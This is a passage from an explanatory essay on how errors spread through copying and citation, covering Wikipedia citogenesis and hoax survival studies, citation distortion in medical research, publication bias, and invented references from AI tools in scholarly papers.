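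### What less checking does, and what correction can do

Under the formula, a larger share of citations is wrong when fewer citers consult the original. Suppose that M is 1 percent. If a fifth of citers consult the original, 0.01/0.208, or 4.8 percent, of citations are wrong. If only a tenth do, the figure is 0.01/0.109, or 9.2 percent. Citers are no more likely to mistype in the second case, but each slip ends up in about nine citations instead of about five.

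A copyist who sometimes checks the original still provides a little evidence. Someone who checks one time in five, and always notices when the original does not support the entry, will pass on every true entry and 80 percent of the false ones. Finding the entry in this person's work multiplies the odds that it is true by 1/0.8, or 1.25. About ten such copyists, each checking separately, would provide as much evidence as the careful dictionary in the earlier example.

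Simkin and Roychowdhury's model does not include correction, so a misprint can be copied forever. The following illustration adds correction, but it is not part of their model and its numbers are invented. The number of copies a false entry leaves behind equals the number people make from it each year multiplied by the number of years before someone corrects the entry.

If an incorrect entry is copied once every two years on average, it produces an average of 2.5 copies in five years. If each copy also stands for five years and is copied at the same rate, the next generation has about 6 copies and the one after that about 16. If someone corrects every entry after one year, the first produces an average of half a copy, the next generation averages a quarter, and the error dies out.

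| Copies per year | Years before correction | Copies left by each entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Growth |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Dividing line |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Extinction |

Mathematicians call this a branching process, and *Theory of citing* uses one to describe how a paper gains citations from year to year. If copying is random and each appearance of an error leads to an average of 2.5 copies, about 11 percent of errors will still die out by chance. If the average is below one, every error eventually dies out.

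The faster an entry is copied, the less time editors have to correct it. At five copies a year, they would have to correct each entry within about ten weeks to keep the average below one copy per entry. This illustration is optimistic because it assumes that someone corrects every copy. At one copy every two years, a downstream copy that stands for ten years will produce five more, however quickly an editor fixes the original.

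### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old student in New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South and Central American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. He gave no source because he had made the name up as a private joke. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa and are unrelated. Nobody had used the phrase online before his edit, but when he searched for it about a year later, he found it on hundreds of websites. If the copies appeared at a steady rate, an editor would have had to remove the name within a day or two, before anyone copied it.

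On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express* and *Metro* all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The *Express* and *Metro* both said there were ten in Cumbria. The shared date and number suggest that the reporters were working from the same material, although three newspapers might look like three independent sources.

Someone then cited a newspaper article in the Wikipedia entry as evidence for the name. This is circular sourcing, because the newspaper had repeated a claim that came from Wikipedia. Whoever added the citation may well have been trying to improve the article, but a later editor who checked whether a published source supported the name would have found one. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's own newspaper, suggests asking whether the information existed before it was in the encyclopedia, and the name "Brazilian aardvark" did not.

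University presses also published the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, Chicago in a bestiary in 2013 and Cambridge in a scholarly book on Dutch Brazil in 2014. The Cambridge book uses the name when introducing a quotation from the naturalist Buffon, who complained that nearly every later naturalist had repeated Marcgrave's mistake about the number of toes on the animal's hind feet.

*The New Yorker* published Eric Randall's account of the hoax on 19 May 2014, and an editor removed the name from Wikipedia, where it had stood for five years and ten months. By then newspapers and scholars had also called coatis Brazilian aardvarks. These writers had not found the name independently of Wikipedia, so their use of it did not confirm it. The Animals and Plants Wiki, a fan site, lists "Brazilian aardvarks" first among other names for coatis.

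Wikipedia's editors call this process citogenesis, and their list of incidents describes several more cases. One editor falsely wrote that the composer Ronnie Hazlehurst was responsible for "Reach", a hit for the pop group S Club 7. Several obituaries repeated the claim, and someone then put it back into Wikipedia citing one of them, which made it look better supported than before. Another editor added a false eleventh name, Wilhelm, to the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's article, and people used the resulting press reports to argue for keeping it. These are false statements about real people rather than fabricated terms, but the sourcing failed in the same way.

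### How citations made a hypothesis look like a fact

A claim can gain authority through citation even when the citations don't form a closed loop. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the citations behind the claim that muscle fibers produce beta amyloid in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that the protein injures them. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations that linked them.

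Four papers with experimental data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, had become authorities in this network. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered a total of 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to all ten papers.

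Much of the apparent support for the claim came through review articles, which summarize other people's findings. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers linked by citations. He found 220,553 paths that supported the claim, and 95 percent of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. The path count overstates the problem, since one citation between well-connected papers can add many paths. Individual citations give a plainer comparison, with 636 supportive and 21 critical in the network.

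Greenberg calls this growth without new data *amplification*. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* uses the word for the act of citing a paper that took a fact from elsewhere instead of going to the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury's copyists do something similar, but a review's author also chooses which papers to pass on to readers. When Greenberg simulated a network in which supportive statements also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

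Some authors misstated what their sources said. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits came before other damage. Another paper found no amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Readers who followed only the latest citation would have had no sign of these changes.

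Greenberg also examined grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. He requested 27 and received nine, eight of which contained biased or invented support for the claim. Nine proposals are too few to generalize about research funding, but they show that the distortions reached people deciding what to fund.

Greenberg's study covers only one claim, and he did no experiments to test it. He showed that the large number of citations was poor evidence for the claim, but a badly supported claim may still be right. Researchers went on disagreeing about it. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before the deposits, whereas *APP in the Neuromuscular Junction for the Development of Sarcopenia*, a 2023 review, still calls the deposits a classical feature of the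 disease.

### When even independent evidence misleads

Copying and selective citation both reduce the number of independent sources behind a claim. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model to show that a false claim can become accepted as fact even if every test of it is independent. In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly and publish every result that supports it, but only some of the results that count against it. Readers update their beliefs correctly from the published results, but don't allow for the unpublished ones. Testing stops when readers are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

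In one of the paper's settings, a test wrongly supports a false claim 5 percent of the time and wrongly contradicts a true claim 20 percent of the time. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80/5, or 16, and a negative result divides them by 95/20, or 4.75. If the claim is false and scientists run 1,000 tests, about 50 come out positive and 950 negative. If scientists publish everything, readers see nineteen negative results for every positive one and soon reject the claim. If scientists publish all the positive results but only one in twenty of the negative ones, readers see about 50 positive and 48 negative. Together, one positive and one negative result multiply the odds by 16/4.75, or about 3.4, so more research makes the false claim look more certain.

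With these error rates, the break-even point comes when scientists publish about 9 percent of negative results. The real figure may not be much higher in some fields. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive studies, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative. They had published another five negative studies as if they were positive, which is worse than not publishing them.

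In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does little good if too few negative results are published, because readers are taking a larger sample of the same biased literature. When tests wrongly support false claims 25 percent of the time and scientists publish fewer than about 30 percent of negative results, stricter standards lead readers to accept *more* false claims. With weak standards, a few early negative results might by chance have led readers to reject a false claim.

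Dictionaries have an equivalent of the unpublished negative result, although Nissen and colleagues do not discuss dictionaries. An editor may search for a word, find no evidence of it and leave it out without saying so. The next compiler then sees only the dictionaries that list the word. Murray's article on *abacot* and Annandale's labeled entry are exceptions because they put the negative result in print.

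Negative results can become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, because contradicting a widely held belief is more surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to their model, readers accepted far fewer false claims. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, however, argues that once a claim is entrenched, authors go on citing it in ways that affirm it, which counteracts the efforts of critics. The two views are compatible, since a journal can publish a refutation that other authors ignore or misuse, as Greenberg's six neglected papers suggest.

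Nissen and colleagues also point out that scientific facts depend on one another. A false one eventually conflicts with others, and researchers have to find out which is wrong. Fabricated terms are much less likely to be caught this way, because little else depends on them. Webster's listing of *dord* would not have made a chemist's calculation fail, and a zoologist could study coatis without knowing whether anyone called them Brazilian aardvarks.

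## How long invented articles survive on Wikipedia

The name "Brazilian aardvark" stayed on Wikipedia for almost six years, but one famous case is weak evidence of how long false entries usually last. Researchers can estimate this better for Wikipedia than for any printed dictionary because Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, with the date and author of each change.

Since January 2006, only people with an account have been able to create articles on the English Wikipedia. In a process called new-page patrol, trusted volunteers monitor a list of all new articles and, since November 2007, have marked them as legitimate or suspicious. An editor who suspects a hoax adds a standard notice to the article. Other editors discuss it, then either delete the article or remove the notice. Anyone can add the notice, even years after an article gets past patrol.

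Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied all 21,218 articles on the English Wikipedia that volunteers had patrolled, flagged and deleted as hoaxes. Volunteers patrolled 80 percent of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95 percent within a day. They deleted 88 percent of the hoaxes within a day of flagging and 99 percent within a month. Most of the variation was in survival time, which Kumar and colleagues measured from patrol to flag.

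### Why detection slows down

Editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, effectively during the patrol itself. The figure rose to 92 percent after a day, 94 percent after a week and 96 percent after a month. About 1 percent of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

A hoax that survived its first day was much more likely to last than a new one. It had a 90 percent chance of surviving another day, a 50 percent chance of another month and an 18 percent chance of another year. The daily rate of detection therefore fell steeply over time.

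| Period after patrol | Standing at the start, per 1,000 hoaxes | Standing at the end | Average chance of a flag per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 80 | 92% |
| Rest of the first week | 80 | 60 | 4.7% |
| Rest of the first month | 60 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Rest of the first year | 40 | 10 | 0.4% |

One explanation for the falling detection rate is that people stop checking articles after patrol. During patrol, someone is responsible for questioning every article. Afterwards, a hoax is usually found only if someone reading the article for another reason happens to know the subject or look at the sources. Another explanation is that patrol removes the clumsy hoaxes and leaves the good ones, which would be hard to spot even if many people were looking. The average detection rate would then fall even if the chance of detecting any particular hoax never changed. The survival figures are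 not enough to tell these explanations apart, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a hoax may last because it is skillful or because a careless patroller let it through and few people read it afterwards.

Ordinary readers don't seem to be a reliable substitute for patrollers. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to be removed sooner, but only weakly (a rank correlation of −0.23, where −1 would be perfect). Kumar and colleagues also found that longer-lived hoaxes had collected more views in total, so hoaxes are not simply removed after a fixed number of views. Each view could still carry a small chance of exposure, since hoaxes that happen to survive longer have more time to collect views.

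These 1,175 hoaxes had a median of 3 views a day. Eighty-six percent had fewer than 10 views a day, 1 percent had at least 100, and 24 hoaxes passed 10,000 views in total. Genuine articles created on the same days had a median of 3.5 views a day, so a hoax that survived its first week was read almost as much as an ordinary new article. In five months of server logs, Kumar and colleagues found that 84 percent of the hoaxes drew readers through links from at most one outside source, counting all search engines as one, and 7 percent from five or more.

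Like the dates for printed entries, these figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has caught. If another 500 have gone undetected for more than a year, the share lasting that long is about 3 percent rather than 1 percent. The data also can't show long survival for recent hoaxes, because one created six months before the study could have lasted only six months by then. However, the figures do include any genuine articles that editors mistakenly deleted as hoaxes.

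### What the lasting hoaxes looked like

Kumar and colleagues studied 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged five or more views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that patrollers had caught, genuine articles wrongly flagged, and genuine articles never flagged.

Lasting hoaxes had a median length of 134 words, against 105 for hoaxes caught at patrol and 71 for unflagged genuine articles. They also contained a larger share of the markup that editors use for links, footnotes, images and fact boxes than hoaxes caught at patrol did. Plain text made up 92 percent of the average hoax caught at patrol, 71 percent of the average lasting hoax and 58 percent of the average genuine article. Kumar and colleagues also counted 960 genuine articles that were wrongly flagged as hoaxes and later cleared, and these averaged 81 percent plain text. Editors seem to have judged partly by formatting,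 which puts newcomers at a disadvantage if they write true articles but format them poorly.

A hoaxer can polish an article but has less control over what the rest of Wikipedia says. Other articles had already mentioned the titles of 60 percent of the genuine articles before anyone created them, compared with 40 percent of the lasting hoaxes and 20 percent of those caught at patrol. Some mentions of hoax titles were false matches, because the search looked only for the title as a string of letters. It would, for example, count an article that named Bob Dylan's song "The Times They Are a-Changin'" as mentioning the newspaper *The Times*.

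Some first mentions of hoaxes were probably planted. For 24 percent of the lasting hoaxes, the first mention was less than an hour old when the article appeared, compared with under 5 percent for genuine articles. Logged-out users wrote 45 percent of the first mentions of hoaxes and 19 percent of those of genuine subjects. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the logged-out users who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers, but could not prove it.

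Hoaxes were also more likely to come from new accounts. Accounts less than an hour old created about 60 percent of the hoaxes caught at patrol, 25 percent of the lasting hoaxes, and only 3 percent of the unflagged genuine articles. But they also created 25 percent of the wrongly flagged articles, so a new account is a reason to check an article but not much of a reason to delete it.

### Human readers and a classifier

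Kumar and colleagues used these traits to train a classifier, a program that sorts hoaxes from genuine articles. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it was right 92 percent of the time. They then ran it over Wikipedia's whole history and found hoaxes nobody had noticed. One of these, a biography of Steve Moertel, a supposed Cairo-born popcorn entrepreneur, had survived for 6 years and 11 months.

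One study tested how well people could spot hoaxes by pairing each of 64 lasting hoaxes with five genuine articles of similar length and formatting. Ten paid online raters judged each of the 320 pairs without searching the web or following links. They picked out the hoax 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier scored 86 percent on the same pairs.

The classifier had an advantage over the raters because it could use the creator's editing history and the links among other articles, which the raters couldn't see. When Kumar and colleagues restricted it to the appearance of the page, it scored 47 percent, about the same as guessing. That version ignored what the articles said, whereas the raters could read them, which evidently helped. The raters also tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was usually the longer one. The genuine article they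 misjudged most often was Țițeica, which only 29 percent of judgments recognized as real.

Even with 92 percent accuracy, the classifier would flag mostly genuine articles on Wikipedia, because hoaxes there are rare. Suppose that one article in 1,000 is a hoax and that the classifier is wrong about 8 percent of hoaxes and 8 percent of genuine articles. Among 100,000 articles, it would catch 92 of the 100 hoaxes and wrongly flag 7,992 genuine articles, or about 87 for every hoax it caught. Editors could reduce the work by starting with the most suspicious articles, but they would still have to check each one by hand.

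### False sentences in genuine articles

Kumar and colleagues left out hoax facts, their term for false statements in articles about real things. Editors had no standard way to tag a single sentence as a hoax, so the researchers had no tags to count. The "Brazilian aardvark" is a hoax fact because it was an invented name for the coati, a real animal.

A researcher who plants false statements knows about all of them, including those that nobody finds. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) reports one such experiment. In November and December 2007, Magnus, a philosopher, added invented statements to articles about philosophers, for example that Bertrand Russell had published poems under the name Christian Bellows. Magnus removed each statement after 48 hours if nobody else had.

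The main difficulty in testing how long false claims survive on Wikipedia was that editors who found one could trace the others. In 2004 Alex Halavais put 13 false claims into Wikipedia from a single account, and editors removed them all within three hours because someone noticed one and checked the account's other edits. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, calls this the association effect. Magnus tried to limit it, but some editors still used one false statement to find another.

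Magnus's raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, cover 36 statements. Editors removed 15, flagged 3 as needing a source and left 18 alone. After adjusting for association and other factors, Magnus counted 10 of 28, or 36 percent, as corrected or flagged.

The timing resembles that of the hoax articles. Editors caught 16 of the 36 planted statements within nine hours, but only two of the remaining 20 in the next day and a half. In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) calls the response swift and gives a median of 2 hours 15 minutes. That can only be the median for the statements editors caught. The median for all 36 can't be much under 48 hours, since half of them were still there after 48 hours.

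Editors did not always remove absurd claims first. A story about Hegel running naked through a house while chanting the Lord's Prayer lasted almost eight hours before an editor removed it. Nobody removed the claim that Nietzsche had written to Queen Victoria about burning unsold books for the insurance. A statement that David Hume used to wrestle with sportsmen in Bristol outlasted the 48 hours. An editor flagged it only after a vandal had added sexual nonsense to the same article. The editor came to clean that up and noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later.

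Magnus tested only one subject, for two days. Other tests ran longer but were no more systematic. The journalist Dan Tynan added an invented fact to a technology executive's biography, where it lasted three months and nearly 200 edits. In a 2015 article republished by the South African site IOL, the *Washington Post* reported that Gregory Kohs, a former editor turned critic of Wikipedia, had put errors into 31 articles and that half the errors were still there after more than two months. Kohs wanted to show that Wikipedia does not correct itself, but Magnus, who did not have that aim, found a similar result.

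Magnus repeated the first experiment fifteen years later and found "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023). Magnus describes the original methods as crude, so the 36 percent is only a rough estimate. Still, the repeat makes it unlikely that Wikipedia had become much quicker at catching small false statements, despite the changes to the site and its community.

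Honest errors can last much longer than two days. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes a study by Haohan Shi and colleagues of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted scientific papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction. These took a median of 3.68 years to correct, even though an editor only had to notice the journal's announcement that the paper was unsound.

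### Three hoaxes that lasted for years

On 29 May 2005, someone in Australia without an account created a two-sentence, unsourced article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god of physical might and earthly knowledge. According to Akarinohon's *Jar'Edo Wens hoax*, a copy of Wikipedia's account, the name was probably "Jared Owens" with the spacing and punctuation changed. An editor corrected the grammar in 2006, and another noted the lack of sources in 2009, but neither flagged the article as a hoax. An anonymous user flagged it in November 2014 after failing to find the god in several works on Aboriginal religion. An administrator deleted the article on 3 March 2015.

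The article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, lasted nine years, nine months and three days before it was deleted, which made it the longest-running hoax then known on Wikipedia. The previous record, according to the Irish news site The Journal, was held by "Pikes on Cliffs", which lasted nine years and eight and a half months. Jar'Edo Wens was flagged after about nine and a half years. The article was short and badly sourced, unlike the typical long-lasting hoax in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Its obscurity seems to have been enough to protect it, since few editors visited the page and fewer still would have known the names of Aboriginal gods.

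The Wikipedia article "Bicholim conflict" described an invented war of 1640–41 between the Portuguese in Goa and the Maratha Empire. Kolbe (2013), in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia*, traces it to the user A-b-a-a-a-a-a-a-b-a, who created it in July 2007. That October it passed review as a "good article", a mark of quality that few articles have. It then failed to win the higher "featured" status. HuffPost's *Wikipedia Hoax 'Bicholim Conflict' Deleted From Site* quotes the objection that it depended on "a few weak sources". Nobody seems to have noticed that the sources did not exist. As with *dord*, people checked how the entry was presented and assumed its basis was sound.

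In August 2011 a user pointed out that the dates in Wikipedia's article on the Bicholim conflict were impossible, but nobody acted. According to Now I Know's *The Bicholim Conflict*, the Maratha leader would have been ten years old and his empire did not yet exist. In December 2012 an editor called ShelfSkewed was working through a list of articles with invalid ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Such errors are usually typing mistakes, but when ShelfSkewed tried to correct the ones in this article, there were no matching books. ShelfSkewed nominated the article for deletion on 29 December, and editors deleted it that day, after almost five and a half years on the site. In 2012 it was still getting 150 to 250 views a month.

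Both articles date from before new-page patrol began in November 2007, so neither went through the check that caught nine out of ten of the hoaxes in the data. They are therefore poor evidence that patrol fails, but they show what happens to a false entry that misses its first inspection. In each case, editors noticed and recorded a fault years before anyone asked whether the subject was real.

**The Zhemao articles.** In 2022 the Chinese novelist Yifan was looking for material when he found a Chinese Wikipedia article on the Kashin silver mine, a medieval Russian mine that never existed. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which quotes a report by Vice, says that the article described peasants discovering the mine in 1344, more than 40,000 slaves and freedmen working it, and even the soil. Yifan then found that the corresponding articles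 on Russian Wikipedia were shorter than the Chinese ones or missing. Redian News' *She Made Up Russian History for a Decade. Wikipedia Just Noticed* adds that a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century.

The author, known as Zhemao, had created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more. Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, reports that a Wikipedia investigation found she controlled at least four accounts and had used them to falsify Chinese and Russian history since 2010. Vice reports that she began creating the 206 articles in 2019. She may have started by editing existing articles and created most of the new ones later, but the two reports don't establish this.

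Several of the signs that Kumar and colleagues found useful would have failed against Zhemao's method. Her accounts were not new, and they lent one another credibility. Her false articles belonged to a large invented history, so a reader who compared them might have found that they agreed. She was exposed by evidence outside her control, in another language edition and in the real paper cited in a footnote.

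### What attracts hoaxes, and how well text gives them away

Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, asked whether hoaxes tend to appear when people are already reading about a subject. They took 83 known hoaxes and looked at the views of the genuine articles that each one linked to. If B is the median traffic to those articles in the week before the hoax appeared and A is the median in the week after, their measure is

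(B − A)/(B + A).

The measure is positive when more of the attention came before the article was created than after. The study compared each hoax with all the genuine articles created on the same day, to account for fluctuations in Wikipedia's traffic. The hoax had a higher value than the average for its day in 75 of 83 cases, and the mean difference was 0.123. If the genuine articles had equal traffic before and after, that difference would mean about 28 percent more traffic before the hoax than after it.

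The reported 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is too narrow to be right. Eight of the 83 differences were not positive, and values that spread out would give an interval more than twenty times as wide. The basic result does not depend on the interval, because 75 positive differences out of 83 are very unlikely to occur by chance. But the hoaxes came from a public list of those that had lasted over a month or attracted press coverage, so the finding may not apply to the thousands that patrollers delete at once. The finding is also only a correlation, and a news event might bring both readers and hoaxers to a subject without the readers attracting the hoaxers.

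In *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) cite this study as showing that hoaxes attract more attention *after* their creation, but it found nearly the opposite. They studied whether a program can recognize a hoax from its text. They collected 311 hoaxes and about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects, so that a program couldn't succeed just by learning which topics hoaxers like. The two groups were almost identical in style, with a median sentence length of 21 or 22 words in both and about the same reading difficulty.

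The hoaxes in this collection had a median length of 1,057 words, compared with 1,777 for the genuine articles. Elebiary and Ciampaglia also found that most hoaxes were about as long as other articles or slightly shorter. Kumar and colleagues had compared their lasting hoaxes with random new articles, many of which are only a few lines long. Length therefore seems to be a less reliable sign of a hoax than it appeared in their comparison.

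Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke scored programs by F1, a measure that falls when a program misses hoaxes or flags genuine articles. A perfect score is 1. The best program, a language model they had trained for the task called RoBERTa-large, scored 0.84 when there were two genuine articles for every hoax and 0.79 when there were a hundred. The scores of some smaller models fell much further, one of them from 0.67 to 0.11. With only the first sentence of each article, RoBERTa-large scored about 0.6. If both types of error were equally common, a score of 0.79 would mean that about one flag in five was false and that the program missed about one hoax in five. Wikipedia probably has far more than a hundred genuine articles for each hoax, so false flags would be more common there.

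A program that used only the dates of an article's edits did about as well, scoring 0.80 at a hundred to one. Hoaxes typically had a burst of edits at the start, a long quiet period and another burst at the end. But Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the final burst to the deletion discussion, which begins only after someone suspects a hoax. An undetected hoax would have just the quiet period, like many genuine articles on obscure subjects.

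More recent work uses language models to look for contradictions between articles. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reports on CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with a given claim and passes them to an editor. The study behind CLAIRE estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the facts on English Wikipedia are inconsistent with others. CLAIRE could have caught the Bicholim conflict if another article gave the dates of the Maratha Empire. It would have been less likely to catch Jar'Edo Wens, because an invented god whom no other article mentions doesn't contradict anything.

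## How invented references and authors enter the scholarly record

Scientific journals, unlike Wikipedia, have editors and outside reviewers read an article before it appears, but they too let through citations of works that do not exist. On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American journal, published a short commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the aging brain, which it retracted on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 report in *谁的锅？* (2026) that the editors had noticed citations they could not verify, and that most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

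The two authors admitted that this happened when they used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to convert a list of PubMed IDs (the numbers that identify papers in the US National Library of Medicine's index) into formatted references. They did not check the result before submitting the commentary. They had also made a figure with generative AI, which the journal's rules forbid.

Converting a PubMed ID to a reference requires looking it up. Each ID belongs to one record, and a program that queries the index returns that record or an error. A language model without access to the index can only write a reference that looks right for the subject. The authors presumably took their IDs from real papers, in which case the conversion replaced real sources with papers nobody had written. If a reference only has a misprinted page number, a reader can still search for the title and authors, but a search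 for one of these titles would have found nothing.

Other journals have retracted papers with invented references. 李 and 梅 also describe a study of Hong Kong's falling birth rate, retracted two months after publication, and an article by an American high-school student in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The journal found signs that someone had manipulated the article's peer review. *Retraction* (2026), a *PLOS One* notice about a paper on making a bacterial toxin in *E. coli*, lists eight references that the editors could not retrieve, three that seemed to contain errors and eight that were irrelevant to the text citing them. A search for missing titles would not have flagged the irrelevant references, because those works exist.

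Even a careful author can miss an invented reference. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper and checked the citations himself. According to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, the journal asked about one of the references a few weeks after he submitted the paper. The tool had added a work that did not exist. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the experience led him to investigate how many such references get into print.

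### Counting titles that match nothing

Retractions are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because editors retract only what somebody has noticed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to find non-existent references, meaning citations whose title matches no published work. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and from three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for journal review.

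A program first searched for each title in an index built from two large academic catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then filtered out the many remaining references that were not to academic works, leaving 2.33 percent unmatched. A second search with cleaner titles reduced this to 1.54 percent, or about 1.7 million references. The program then searched for those titles in Google Scholar.

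Many of the references that survive such a search are real works that no catalogue lists, or titles that the program garbled. There were plenty of them before anyone used ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which individual references were false. The unmatched rate had been fairly steady from 2020 to late 2022, so they took it as the normal level of failure and estimated the excess over it with a regression. In simplified form,

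invented references in a month = (U − B) × N,

where N is the number of references, U is the share that match nothing and B is the share that matched nothing before language models came into wide use. For arXiv in August 2025, U − B was 0.39 percent and the estimate was 3,353, so N must have been about 860,000.

| Collection | Contents | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
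|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52. Its references came from publication metadata rather than the papers themselves. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the baseline, which would remove the effect of a constant flaw in that metadata but not a growing one. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total because it is so large, and its figure is estimated from a random tenth of its recent papers.

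Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. The estimate assumes that the trend to August continued until December, and its last few digits mean very little. They regard the total as a lower bound because their search tolerated misspellings and checked only titles, so it would miss a reference that combined a real title with invented authors.

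The estimate could still be too high if B changed. If researchers began to cite more works that catalogues are slow to list, U would rise even if nobody used a language model. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts had more of the wording typical of language models also had more excess references (correlation 0.44). That is suggestive, but a fast-moving field such as computer science might both use more AI and cite more very recent work. The better evidence is probably that individual papers show the same pattern, and that the rate rose in all four collections even though they cover different subjects and store references differently.

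### One false title among forty

Zhao and colleagues found that the rise in papers with invented references was mostly among papers where these made up a small share of the list. This suggests that the problem is not mainly a few careless authors submitting papers written almost entirely by machine. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing grew by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the figures were 1.4 and 0.02 points. On SSRN, they were 7.4 and 2.0 points, so badly contaminated papers are a larger part of the problem there.

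Spot checks can easily miss a single false title. If one of a paper's forty references is invented, someone who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of checking the invented one. Readers who tested *Appletons'* by looking up a few people they knew about were similarly unlikely to come across an invented entry.

Papers that cited invented works tended to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior one, had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers. Solo authors and small teams also cited invented works at higher rates. Someone who does not know a field well is less likely to find an unfamiliar title suspicious, and a solo author has no co-author to ask. By 2025 these less experienced researchers had largely caught up in output, so the people most likely to cite invented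 works were writing many more papers than before.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Publication delays can't fully explain this lag. Topaz pointed out to 林 that a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, but preprints avoid most of this delay, and the rate in preprints rose sharply at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools that put together citations automatically, such as AI search and research assistants, may have caused the rise.

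Language models have since become much better at citing real works. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did. Zhao and colleagues' data end in 2025, so the rate of invented citations in new papers may have fallen since. Any fall may have been delayed, though, because authors keep using older and cheaper models and journals take months to publish accepted papers.

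### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they go online. They do not audit reference lists, but they do turn away a lot of poor work, and by August 2025 non-existent references made up 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. In May 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to the news that researchers who use such references would face an arXiv ban, which came too late to affect these figures.

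Most invented references in preprints remained when journals published the papers. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. The sample includes only papers that journals accepted, so the figure reflects how often editors, reviewers or authors removed invented references before publication, and leaves out papers that journals rejected because of them.

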